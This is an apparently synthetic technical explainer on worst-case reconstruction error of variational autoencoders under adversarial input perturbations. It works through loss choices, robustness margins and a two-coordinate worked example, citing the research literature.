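# Worst-case reconstruction error of variational autoencoders under adversarial input perturbation

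## How a variational autoencoder reconstructs an input, and how a small change can mislead it

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a machine-learning model that compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. People use VAEs to generate and compress images, to flag unusual data, and to give other systems a compact description of what a camera or sensor records. Anyone who can alter the input can also alter what the VAE rebuilds. The worst-case reconstruction error is the largest damage, by some chosen measure, that a deliberate change to the input can do without exceeding a small permitted size.

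Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) defines the term as a worst-case alteration that looks harmless to a person but causes a model to make mistakes. Most work on the subject concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, still describe autoencoders as less studied. As an example of the possible harm, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, imagine a sender who transmits an innocent-looking contract through an autoencoder used for compression, and a recipient whose reconstructed copy is a different contract.

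### From input to reconstruction

An ordinary autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into something like the input. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made the code random. Their encoder takes an input x and returns two lists of numbers, the encoder mean μ(x) and the encoder standard deviation σ(x). Together these fix a Gaussian distribution, written q(z|x), over the code z, whose entries are the latent variables. The model then draws a list of standard Gaussian noise η and computes

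z = μ(x) + σ(x)η,

multiplying entry by entry. The decoder takes this latent sample and returns the reconstruction g(z). Strictly speaking the decoder also defines a distribution, p(x|z), and g(z) is its mean.

A second pass with the same x draws a new η and gives a different reconstruction. Decoding the encoder mean instead of a random sample gives a fixed output, the mean reconstruction g(μ(x)). Despite its name, g(μ(x)) is generally not the average of the random reconstructions, because a nonlinear decoder generally does not map the average code to the average output.

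Writing the sample as a formula in η is called the reparameterization trick. Because all the randomness is in η, which does not depend on the network's weights, a training algorithm can differentiate the output with respect to those weights. An attacker can likewise differentiate the output with respect to the input.

Training also needs a prior p(z), a distribution over codes that holds before the model sees any input. The usual choice is the standard Gaussian N(0, I). The algorithm adjusts encoder and decoder together to maximize the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

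ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation E runs over latent samples z from q(z|x). The first term rewards good reconstruction. If the decoder's distribution is Gaussian with variance v, this term equals a constant minus the expected squared distance between x and g(z), divided by 2v. The second term subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is never negative. For the Gaussians here it has a closed form, ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²), with one summand for each latent variable. It is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The two terms pull against each other: a small σ(x) makes the reconstruction sharper and raises the KL cost.

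The "lower bound" in the name comes from an identity that Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, use to derive the objective:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

Here p(z|x) is the exact posterior, the distribution over codes that the prior and decoder imply for x under Bayes' rule. The last term cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood of the input. Raising the ELBO makes the data more probable under the model, brings the encoder closer to the exact posterior, or does both.

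Training evaluates the ELBO only at the training inputs, which matters for robustness. The noise η trains the decoder on a small neighborhood of each code, but no term in the standard objective measures the reconstruction when the encoder's input x is slightly perturbed.

### Perturbations and budgets

An attacker replaces the input x with x + δ, where the perturbation δ has a norm of at most c, called the budget. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so for an image, an l∞ budget limits how much any single pixel can change.

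The choice of norm makes a large difference in high dimensions. An l∞ budget of 0.05 on an image of 784 pixels lets every pixel change by 0.05, which gives a perturbation with an l2 length of √784 × 0.05 = 1.4. An l2 budget of 1.4 allows that same perturbation, but it also allows a change of 1.4 to a single pixel. Comparing two robustness figures for the same model therefore requires knowing the norm and budget used for each.

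Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues specify that the attacker changes only the input to a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. "Robustness" can also refer to a different problem, how to train a sound VAE when some of the training data are corrupt and affect the weights it learns. A VAE could handle corrupt training data well and still be easy to mislead after training, or the reverse.

### Why the classifier's test does not carry over

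An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, so each input has a natural safety margin, the radius of the largest ball around it in which the label stays the same. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why a VAE has no such margin. First, its outputs are continuous, so practically any change to the input shifts the reconstruction by some amount. Second, its outputs are random, so two reconstructions of the same input differ, and every VAE would fail a test that required an unchanged output, even with no perturbation.

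Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) encountered the first problem in an early attack on these models, described in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. They took 25 pairs of images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and house numbers, and tried to make the VAE turn the first image of each pair into the second. They found no point at which the attack suddenly succeeded. Each gain in similarity to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion of the input, until the attack had essentially reached the target. Classifiers behaved the same way when the researchers looked at the raw scores behind the class probabilities. The sudden flip came from the final step, which converts those scores into probabilities. The clear test of success for classifiers is therefore partly a product of that step, and a VAE has no equivalent.

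Measuring robustness therefore requires deciding how far the reconstruction has to move, and how often, to count as damaged. Camuto and colleagues call a model r-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to move by at most a distance r.

### Measuring sensitivity

Two standard tools describe how strongly a function reacts to its input. The Jacobian of the encoder mean at x is the table of its partial derivatives, with entries Jᵢⱼ = ∂μᵢ/∂xⱼ. Each entry gives the rate at which one latent mean changes as one input coordinate changes. For a small perturbation,

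μ(x + δ) ≈ μ(x) + Jδ,

and the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector's length, its largest singular value, gives the worst case near x. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J, is easier to compute and never smaller than that factor.

The Jacobian is local: it describes one input and its immediate surroundings. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, define it for a function f as the least M such that

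‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ M‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If M is 5, no change to the input can move the output by more than five times its own length.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the full path from input to mean reconstruction is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's. The product of the encoder's and decoder's Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the full path. This bound can be loose, because the encoder may stretch changes most along a latent direction that barely affects the decoder's output.

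### A VAE with two coordinates

A very small model shows how perfect behavior on normal data can go together with high sensitivity. Inputs have two coordinates, x = (x₁, x₂), and all normal data lie on a line, at points of the form (s, 0). There is one latent variable. The model is:

- encoder mean: μ(x) = x₁ + √24·x₂
- encoder standard deviation: σ(x) = 0.1
- decoder: g(z) = (z, 0)

On normal data the mean reconstruction is exact, because the encoder maps (s, 0) to the code s and the decoder maps s back to (s, 0). Sampling adds a little noise, so two reconstructions of the same input lie about 0.11 apart on average.

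The Jacobian of the encoder mean is the row (1, √24), whose length is √(1 + 24) = 5. Since the function is linear, 5 is also its Lipschitz constant. The decoder's constant is 1, so the Lipschitz bound from input to mean reconstruction is also 5, and this model attains it. For the input (1, 0) and an l2 budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation points along the Jacobian and is roughly (0.02, 0.098). It moves the encoder mean from 1 to 1.5, and the mean reconstruction from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0). The shift of 0.5 in the encoder mean is five times the size of the perturbation and equals five standard deviations of the sampling noise.

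Other perturbations of the same length shift the reconstruction much less. The change (0.1, 0) runs along the data line and moves the reconstruction by 0.1, which is correct because (1.1, 0) is also a normal input. The change (0.098, −0.02) does not affect the encoder mean, because the contributions of its two components cancel. An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs always has such directions, at least to first order, so almost all input changes shift the reconstruction, but not every one. If the l∞ norm of the perturbation is limited to 0.1 instead, the worst choice is (0.1, 0.1), which shifts the reconstruction by about 0.59.

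### Why training permits this

If we replace √24 in the encoder with any other number a, the encoder mean on the training data is still s, because x₂ is always 0 there. The reconstructions and the ELBO therefore stay the same, so training does not favor a = 0 over a = √24. The slope of the objective with respect to a is exactly zero, and gradient descent leaves a at its random initial value.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this mechanism leaves trained two-layer classifiers fragile, though their theorem does not cover VAEs. They assumed that the training data lie on a flat subspace, a higher-dimensional version of the line above, and showed that the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace keep their initial random values. The trained network therefore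 has large gradients in those directions, and under further conditions a small step along them flips the label. The result about the weights also holds for the first layer of any fully connected encoder trained by plain gradient descent, because each update to that layer is a combination of training inputs. They also found that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the effect.

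Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* that even a perfect optimum of the training objective determines a VAE's encoder only at the training examples, and that beyond them "we have no control over the encoder". They also derive a formula for the exact posterior in the linear case. For the decoder (z, 0) with variance v, the posterior mean is x₁/(1 + v), which does not depend on x₂. Setting v = 1/99 makes the posterior standard deviation exactly 0.1 and the mean 0.99·x₁. The example's encoder is therefore almost ideal along the line but badly wrong across it, and the error is not due to the decoder.

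The example's weight of √24, about 4.9, is large for a single weight. Melamed and colleagues draw initial weights with variance 1/d for inputs of d coordinates, so with d = 2 a weight of 4.9 would lie nearly seven standard deviations out. But images have many coordinates, and many small weights can have the same combined effect. If an encoder has 600 unused directions with a weight of 0.2 on each, its squared weights also sum to 600 × 0.04 = 24. Unused or nearly unused directions are common in practice. In the MNIST set of handwritten digits, which has 784 pixels per image, Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other directions account for the remaining 5%, so real data constrain them weakly, whereas the example leaves one direction completely unconstrained.

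The version with 600 directions also shows why the perturbation must be chosen deliberately. A random perturbation of length c typically moves the latent mean by only about 0.2c, because most of it points in directions that have little effect on the mean. The worst perturbation of that length moves it by 5c, about 25 times as far, so a developer who tested such a model with random noise would see almost nothing wrong.

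How much a small input change shifts a real encoder's output has to be measured. In early experiments, Tabacof and colleagues reported that distortions of the size that fools a classifier barely changed VAE reconstructions. But Ramanaik and colleagues note that attacks on autoencoders often stall before they find the worst perturbation, so a model can look more robust than it is.

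## Choosing the loss when the reconstruction is random

Searching for the worst perturbation requires a definition of "worst". Several definitions are reasonable for a VAE, because its output is random and can be compared with more than one thing. For the same model and perturbation budget, these definitions give different error values and sometimes different worst perturbations.

### The general form

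Let a be the reference point that the reconstruction should resemble, and let ℓ be a loss that grows as the reconstruction moves away from a. Let z_δ be the latent sample that the encoder draws, with noise η, for the perturbed input x + δ.

The worst-case expected error at x is the largest average loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Averaging it over the data gives a single figure for the model:

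R(c) = E_x [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ c of E_η[ ℓ(g(z_δ), a) ] ].

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call an average of local maxima like this one the adversarial risk. It is a compromise between the ordinary average loss, which can be low even when a few inputs fail badly, and the largest loss over all possible inputs, which would expose those failures but requires searching the whole input space. The computation needed for that search can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

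Their definition requires the perturbed input to be a possible data point, and this restriction matters for VAEs. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, it would allow only moves along the data line. At a budget of 0.08, the worst expected squared error would then be about 0.016, compared with 0.17 over the full ball of perturbations. VAE researchers generally search the full ball, as Uesato and colleagues do in their own attacks.

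An attack can miss the worst perturbation, so a measured value of R(c) is only a lower bound on the true value, and the gap can be large. Uesato and colleagues re-tested one defense for image classifiers that had kept 75% accuracy under the original evaluation, and a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to below 10%.

An average over inputs also doesn't show how the damage is spread across them. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget moves the output distribution by more than a set amount.

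### What to compare the reconstruction with

Comparing the reconstruction with the original input x makes sense when someone needs x back, as in compression or transmission. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) considers an attacker on image transmission who tries to push the distortion between the source and its reconstruction above a target with as little power as possible. The drawback of comparing with x is that the measured error includes errors the model makes without any attack.

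Measuring distance from the clean mean reconstruction g(μ(x)) removes those errors and isolates what the attacker changed. Ramanaik and colleagues do this. Camuto and colleagues describe their maximum damage attack, a search for the perturbation that moves the reconstruction furthest, as maximizing the distance to the original data point, but their formula measures the distance to g(μ(x)). Anyone reproducing their numbers should follow the formula. With this reference, however, a VAE that ignores its input and always returns the same gray image would score as perfectly robust.

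An independent clean sample is a second random reconstruction of x, with its own noise. Barrett and colleagues use it in their version of the maximum damage attack, and Camuto and colleagues' general definition of r-robustness also leaves both outputs random. An independent sample suits a system that processes the same scene twice and compares the results.

The last candidate is the perturbed input x + δ. An anomaly detector has to use it, because the detector has no access to the original. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) attacks detectors that label an image as generated when a known autoencoder reconstructs it closely. The attack maximizes the distance between the perturbed image and its reconstruction.

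The example model gives the following expected squared errors for the input (1, 0) and an l2 budget of 0.08.

| Reference point | No perturbation | Worst case | Worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.01 | 0.17 | ±(0.016, 0.078) |
| Clean mean reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.17 | ±(0.016, 0.078) |
| Independent clean sample | 0.02 | 0.18 | ±(0.016, 0.078) |
| Perturbed input | 0.01 | 0.17 | (0, ±0.08) |

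For a fixed reference, the expected squared error is the squared distance from the reference to the average reconstruction, plus the variance of the reconstruction. The worst perturbation shifts the encoder mean by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4, which contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and the sampling noise contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.17. If the reference is instead an independent clean sample, its sampling noise adds another 0.01, which brings the expected error to 0.18.

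Using the original input or the clean mean reconstruction as the reference gives the same result here only because the model reconstructs (1, 0) exactly. The input (1, 0.05), slightly off the data line, has a mean reconstruction of about (1.245, 0), so its expected squared error against the original is already 0.07 without an attack. The best attack pushes the input further in the same direction and raises this error to 0.43. The worst-case error against the clean mean reconstruction is still 0.17. A study that uses the original input as its reference should therefore report the clean error next to the attacked one.

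Measuring error against the perturbed input also gives 0.17, but for a different perturbation. Moving along the data line to (1.08, 0) adds no error, because the model reconstructs that point as well as the original. The attacker increases the error most by moving straight off the line, because the model cannot reproduce that displacement. A perturbation that is optimal for misleading a recipient is therefore not quite optimal for misleading a detector, even in a model this simple.

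The triangle inequality limits how much the choice of reference point matters. Distances to x and to g(μ(x)) differ by at most the clean error of the mean reconstruction, and distances to x and to x + δ differ by at most the length of δ. If an attack moves the reconstruction much further than both, all three reference points give nearly the same error. The results diverge when the attack moves the reconstruction by about as much as the model's ordinary error, which is common for VAEs that produce blurry images.

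### Whether the attacker knows the noise

In the formula for R(c), the attacker chooses δ first and the VAE draws η afterwards. If the attacker knows η in advance, the maximum moves inside the average:

E_η[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ c of ℓ(g(z_δ), a) ].

This quantity is never smaller than the worst-case expected error. For any allowed perturbation δ′ and any noise draw, the loss under δ′ is at most the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause with that draw. Averaging over the draws shows that the expected loss under δ′ is at most the average of these maxima. This holds for every δ′, including the one with the highest expected loss. The two quantities are equal only if a single perturbation is worst for almost every draw.

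In the example no single perturbation is. Shifting the encoder mean by +0.4 or by −0.4 does equal damage on average. An attacker who does not know the noise has to pick one, and half the time the noise partly cancels the shift. An attacker who knows η pushes in whichever direction the noise already points, so the reconstruction ends up 0.4 + 0.1|η| from the clean mean reconstruction. The average of |η| for standard Gaussian noise is about 0.80, and the expected squared error becomes

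0.16 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.01 ≈ 0.23.

Knowing the noise lets this attacker do 0.06 more damage, an increase of about a third. The relative increase shrinks as the shift grows compared with the noise.

Published formulas often leave the order of maximizing and averaging open. The maximum damage formula of Camuto and colleagues contains η but no average over it, and the version by Barrett and colleagues contains two latent samples and no average. The result then depends on the implementation. Code that holds one η fixed during the search finds the worst perturbation for that draw, whereas code that draws a new η at each gradient step follows the gradient of the expected loss, apart from random error. Researchers who attack randomized classifiers also average over the network's noise when they compute the perturbation. Pinot and colleagues tested their own noisy networks with this kind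 of attack, because noise that only makes the attacker's gradients unreliable can make a model look robust.

For most systems, the worst-case expected error is the right quantity because the VAE draws its noise after the input arrives. The average of the maxima applies when the attacker can predict the random numbers, for instance because the software uses a fixed seed. It is also a safe choice when it is unclear which case applies. If a system decodes the encoder mean without sampling, there is no noise for the attacker to predict, and the squared error in the example is 0.16. Barrett and colleagues keep the sampling step in their analysis of deployed models because the robustness of a later task may depend on it.

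The same inequality applies to the average over inputs. Ramanaik and colleagues test both perturbations computed separately for each image and universal perturbations, which apply the same δ to every image in the dataset. The best universal perturbation cannot do more damage on average than the best individual ones, so a model's result under universal attack understates R(c).

### Comparing distributions instead of samples

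The example model has an error of 0.02 even when δ = 0 if the error is measured against an independent clean sample. Comparing the distributions the samples come from avoids this problem, since the distance between a distribution and itself is zero.

The Wasserstein distance does this while still measuring how far the reconstruction moves. A coupling of two distributions is a rule for drawing a pair of samples, one from each distribution, that may depend on each other. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest expected squared distance between the paired samples that any coupling achieves. If the distributions are identical, a coupling can use the same sample for both, so the distance is zero. Drawing the samples independently is also a coupling, though usually not the best one, so the squared Wasserstein-2 distance never exceeds the expected squared distance between independent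 samples.

For the Gaussians that a VAE's encoder returns there is a closed form:

W₂² = ‖μ(x + δ) − μ(x)‖² + ‖σ(x + δ) − σ(x)‖².

In the example, σ is constant and the encoder mean moves by 0.4, so the worst-case Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.4. Its square is 0.16, compared with 0.18 for independent samples. The best coupling uses the same η for both encodings, so every pair is 0.4 apart. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker as looking for the perturbation that maximizes the Wasserstein distance between the clean and perturbed encodings. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) covers the wider family of order-p distances. Higher orders give more weight to the largest moves, but in this example all of them equal 0.4 because every point moves equally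 far.

Attacks also change σ in real encoders, but this seems to matter less. Camuto and colleagues attacked 25 inputs per model on three image datasets and passed the perturbed input to the encoder mean only, to the standard deviation only, or to both. They found that the change in the mean caused most of the damage.

The KL divergence is the other common choice. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) adds the worst-case KL divergence between clean and perturbed encodings to the VAE's training objective, and the attacker in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) maximizes either that or the Wasserstein distance. For one latent variable with clean values μ, σ and perturbed values μ′, σ′, the divergence from the clean encoding to the perturbed one is

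log(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/(2σ′²) − ½.

With equal standard deviations, the KL divergence reduces to (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), which is 0.16/0.02 = 8 in the example. It therefore measures the shift in units of the encoder's noise. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts the divergence from 8 to 2, although the mean moves just as far and the expected squared error of the reconstruction rises from 0.17 to 0.20. A model can therefore lower its KL divergence by adding noise. Pinot and colleagues proved a general result of this type for Gaussian noise, in which the bound on how far the output distribution can diverge falls as the noise variance grows.

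The KL divergence also goes to infinity as σ shrinks to zero, so it is useless for an ordinary autoencoder with a fixed code. Ramanaik and colleagues left it out of their comparison because many of the representations they attack are not distributions. It is asymmetric as well. If a perturbation doubles σ and leaves the mean alone, the KL divergence is 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other, so papers should report the direction along with the value.

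Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) uses it to analyze how close a defense brings the encoding of an attacked input to that of the clean input. The distance cannot exceed 1, and it quickly approaches 1 as the attack budget grows. In the example it is 0.95 at a budget of 0.08 and 0.9999 at 0.16, although the second attack moves the reconstruction twice as far. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out that total variation is the Wasserstein distance when any two unequal outputs count as one unit apart. That suits class labels, where all errors count the same, but errors in an image vary in size. The paper leaves open which measure is best in general, but suggests that a measure should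 fit the task, be strong enough to bound other measures, and be easy to compute. For reconstructions, the first criterion favors the Wasserstein distance.

The KL divergence has one advantage when the attack targets encodings but the concern is the reconstructions. A small KL divergence between two encodings guarantees a small one between their reconstructions, whatever the decoder does. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which applying a fixed function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. Pinot and colleagues use this inequality for Rényi divergences, a family with the KL divergence as a limiting case. The Wasserstein distance has no such guarantee, and a decoder with Lipschitz constant 10 can make it ten times as large. However, a small KL divergence means only that the outputs are statistically hard to tell apart, and the few that do differ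 may differ by any amount.

Developers who pass encodings to another system will usually want the Wasserstein distance if they know how sensitive that system is. The KL divergence is more useful if they know nothing about the system.

### Pixels, perception and the ELBO

Most work on VAEs measures reconstruction error by l2 distance in pixel space. Barrett and colleagues use it because earlier theory did and because it corresponds to the log-probability under a Gaussian decoder. Its main weakness is that it weights all pixels equally. Shifting a striped texture by one pixel produces a large distance, even though the change is barely visible. Changing one digit of a sum in a contract may matter a great deal but produces only a small distance.

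Perceptual distances are designed to match human judgment more closely. The attack by Demchenko and colleagues uses LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The detectors they target also use LPIPS, so the attacker's loss matches the score that decides the outcome. For other purposes, a search that maximizes LPIPS may find changes that affect the network's features but that a person would not notice. LPIPS could also miss the altered digit in the contract.

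An attacker can maximize a different loss from the one a study reports. Ramanaik and colleagues ran searches with l2, Wasserstein and cosine distances, then measured all the damage in l2. No distance was best for every model. For one autoencoder with a diffusion-based decoder, searching with cosine distance caused the most l2 damage.

The loss can also use the model's own probabilities. Camuto and colleagues score an attack by how much the original input's log-likelihood drops when the decoder starts from the perturbed encoding, divided by its log-likelihood before the attack. With a Gaussian decoder, this amounts to a rescaled squared pixel distance. The division is risky because the log-likelihood of continuous data can be close to zero, which makes the ratio very large.

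Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, go further and define robustness by the worst-case ELBO,

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ c of ELBO(x + δ).

They consider an attacker who makes a normal input look improbable to the model, and leave the opposite attack, making an abnormal input look normal, for future work. On ten MNIST digits, an attack with an l∞ budget of 0.1 lowered a standard VAE's ELBO from −28.28 to −113.97. The definition also allows proofs, because one can compute a value below which no perturbation can lower the ELBO.

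The worst-case ELBO, though, measures reconstruction damage only indirectly. Its reconstruction term compares x + δ with the reconstruction of x + δ, as a detector does. That term also depends on the decoder variance v, so two models with different v have ELBO losses on different scales. The KL term depends on the code's position in latent space and not on the decoder's output, so a perturbation could lower the ELBO by moving a latent variable that the decoder does not use, without changing the reconstruction.

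In the example with v = 1/99, which makes the encoder nearly ideal on the data line, the perturbation (0, 0.08) lowers the ELBO by 8.4. The reconstruction term accounts for 7.9 of this, and the rest comes from the code moving away from the prior's center at 0. The opposite perturbation, (0, −0.08), damages the reconstruction equally but moves the code towards 0, so the ELBO falls by only 7.6.

We can also split the fall of 8.4 using the identity that links the ELBO to log p(x). The exact log-likelihood of the input drops by only 0.3 under this perturbation, because (1, 0.08) is still a fairly ordinary point under the prior and decoder. The other 8.1 is the increase in the gap between the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior. A high worst-case ELBO guarantees that the input stays probable under every allowed perturbation, which is what someone who uses a VAE to estimate probabilities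 needs, but a low one may only mean that the encoder approximates the posterior badly while the input remains about as probable as before.

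## Setting a threshold for how far a reconstruction may move

The losses in the previous section measure how much damage a perturbation does, but they don't set a limit on acceptable damage. A developer needs such a limit to approve or reject a model. The usual approach is to pick a distance r and count a reconstruction as damaged only if it moves further than r.

### From distances to probabilities

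Write D for the distance between the reconstruction of the perturbed input and the reference point a:

D = ‖g(z_δ) − a‖₂.

D is random because the latent sample is. The threshold loss equals 1 if D > r and 0 otherwise, so its average over the noise is

1 × P(D > r) + 0 × P(D ≤ r) = P(D > r).

The expected threshold loss is therefore the probability that the reconstruction moves by more than r. With this loss in the formula for R(c), the attacker looks for the perturbation most likely to move the reconstruction by more than r, and R(c) is the average of the resulting probabilities over the data.

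In the two-coordinate example, with r = 0.5 and the clean mean reconstruction as the reference, the worst perturbation of length c shifts the encoder mean by 5c, so D = |5c + 0.1η|. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 0.6% at a budget of 0.05, 16% at 0.08, 50% at 0.10 and 84% at 0.12. Without sampling noise, the probability would jump from 0 to 1 at a budget of 0.10, much as a classifier's output flips suddenly. The noise makes the change gradual.

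### Robustness to one perturbation and to all of them

In this notation, the r-robustness of Camuto and colleagues is the condition

P(D ≤ r) > P(D > r).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as an expected threshold loss below one half. They mention that another level could replace one half, and Barrett and colleagues build their work on that version. A model is (r, ε)-robust to δ if

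P(D ≤ r) > ε,

which makes 1 − ε the failure probability that the user tolerates.

Both definitions concern a single perturbation. The robustness margin extends them to all perturbations up to a certain size. It is the largest radius R such that the model is (r, ε)-robust to every perturbation δ with norm less than R. As the maximum perturbation size grows, the worst-case probability of exceeding r cannot fall, and the margin is the size at which this probability reaches 1 − ε.

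Camuto and colleagues define the margin R so that the property holds if and only if the perturbation is shorter than R. This is too strong, because some longer perturbations are harmless, such as those in the example that leave the encoder mean unchanged. Barrett and colleagues require only that the property hold for perturbations shorter than R, and this is the version to use.

The two margins also use different reference points: the clean mean reconstruction for Camuto and colleagues, and an independent clean sample for Barrett and colleagues. Camuto and colleagues also fix the encoder standard deviation at its clean value, which makes no difference in the example because σ is constant there. With r = 0.5, the margins are:

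| Level ε | Against the clean mean reconstruction | Against an independent clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| 0.9999 | 0.026 | none |

At level 0.5, the noise is equally likely to add to the shift or subtract from it, so the shift itself has to reach 0.5, which takes a perturbation of length 0.5/5 = 0.100. Level 0.9 must leave room for all but the worst tenth of the noise. A standard Gaussian exceeds 1.28 with probability 0.1, so the margin R solves 5R + 1.28 × 0.1 = 0.5, which gives 0.074. An independent clean sample has its own noise, and the difference between the two samples has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2 = 0.141. Replacing 0.1 with 0.141 in the equation gives 0.064. In the last row, the model fails even without an attack, because two clean reconstructions of the same input differ by more than 0.5 about four times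 in 10,000.

Camuto and colleagues average the margin over the data to give each model a single figure. This average can be large even if some inputs have no margin, so it is worth also reporting the share of inputs whose margin exceeds the expected budget.

### The condition as a quantile

The ε-quantile of D is the distance that D stays below with probability ε. The 0.5-quantile is the median. If D has a continuous distribution without gaps, then

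P(D ≤ r) > ε exactly when the ε-quantile of D is less than r.

So r-robustness is a condition on the median distance, and (r, ε)-robustness is the same condition on a higher or lower quantile. We can therefore avoid fixing r in advance by fixing ε and the budget, finding the worst perturbation, and reporting the quantile itself. At a budget of 0.08, the example has a worst-case median of 0.40 and a worst-case 0.9-quantile of 0.53, which readers can compare with whatever threshold they need. Camuto and colleagues similarly treat the smallest r for which a model is r-robust as a measure of its robustness.

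A quantile does not depend on how bad the excluded outcomes are. Suppose that, under attack, one model's reconstruction always moves by 0.3, while another's moves by 0.1 in 91% of draws and by 100 in the remaining 9%. Both are (0.5, 0.9)-robust, and the second has the lower 0.9-quantile, but its mean distance is 9.1, compared with 0.3 for the first. A VAE can behave like the second model if its decoder has a sharp boundary in latent space and the encoder mean lies 1.34 standard deviations from that boundary.

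Markov's inequality links the two kinds of measure. Applied to the squared distance, it gives

P(D > r) ≤ E[D²]/r².

A small worst-case mean therefore guarantees a small probability of exceeding r, and Barrett and colleagues use the inequality this way for one of their lower bounds on the margin. But the guarantee can be weak. At a budget of 0.08, the example's worst-case expected squared error is 0.17, so the inequality limits the probability only to 0.17/0.25 = 68%, although the true probability is 16%.

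Conversely, robustness limits the mean distance only if the distance has a maximum. Two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can't be more than √784 = 28 apart. An r-robust reconstruction with r = 4 could still have a mean distance of nearly 16 if it moved by 4 in just over half of the draws and by 28 in the rest.

Averaging the errors beyond the quantile shows how large they are, which the quantile alone does not. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) borrows this measure from finance, where the quantile of a loss is called its value-at-risk and the average of the losses beyond it is the conditional value-at-risk. The conditional value-at-risk is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile, so it is never smaller than the quantile and is easier to minimize during training. For the two models above, the average over the worst tenth of draws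 is 0.3 and about 90. For the example VAE at a budget of 0.08 it is 0.58, only slightly above the 0.9-quantile of 0.53, because Gaussian noise passed through a linear decoder produces no rare, extremely large errors. Real decoders are nonlinear, so a study that reports a quantile should also report the tail average.

### How small r can be

If r is smaller than the median movement that sampling causes on its own, the model isn't r-robust to any perturbation of length zero or slightly more, and the margin is meaningless. Camuto and colleagues propose a minimum:

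r > √(2 Tr Σ), with Σ = J_g diag(σ²) J_gᵀ.

Here J_g is the decoder's Jacobian at the clean encoder mean, and diag(σ²) is the diagonal matrix of the encoder's variances. If the decoder is close to linear over the range of the noise, Σ is the covariance of the clean reconstruction, and its trace Tr Σ is the expected squared distance between the reconstruction and its mean.

The formula comes from Markov's inequality. Without a perturbation, P(D > r) is at most Tr Σ/r², which is less than one half when r² > 2 Tr Σ. The paper's appendix describes this condition as necessary, but the argument shows only that it is sufficient, so a smaller r might also work. The main text refers more carefully to the smallest r for which the authors "can confirm robustness".

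The example shows that a smaller r can work. Its Σ has one nonzero entry, 0.1² = 0.01, so the formula gives √0.02 = 0.141, while the true median of |0.1η| is 0.067. A threshold of 0.1 is below the formula's value, yet 68% of clean reconstructions stay within it. Treating the condition as necessary would wrongly rule out every threshold between 0.067 and 0.141.

The formula overshoots by a factor of 2.1 here and by less when more latent variables contribute. The MNIST models of Camuto and colleagues have 20 latent variables, and if all 20 contributed equally, the factor would be 1.44. The factor approaches √2 as the number of contributing variables grows, because the squared distance then varies little around its mean.

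Although the proposition covers "any input and perturbation", the condition also gives no information about attacked inputs, because its right-hand side depends only on the clean encoding. In the example, r = 0.2 easily satisfies the condition, but a perturbation of length 0.1 still moves the reconstruction by about 0.5.

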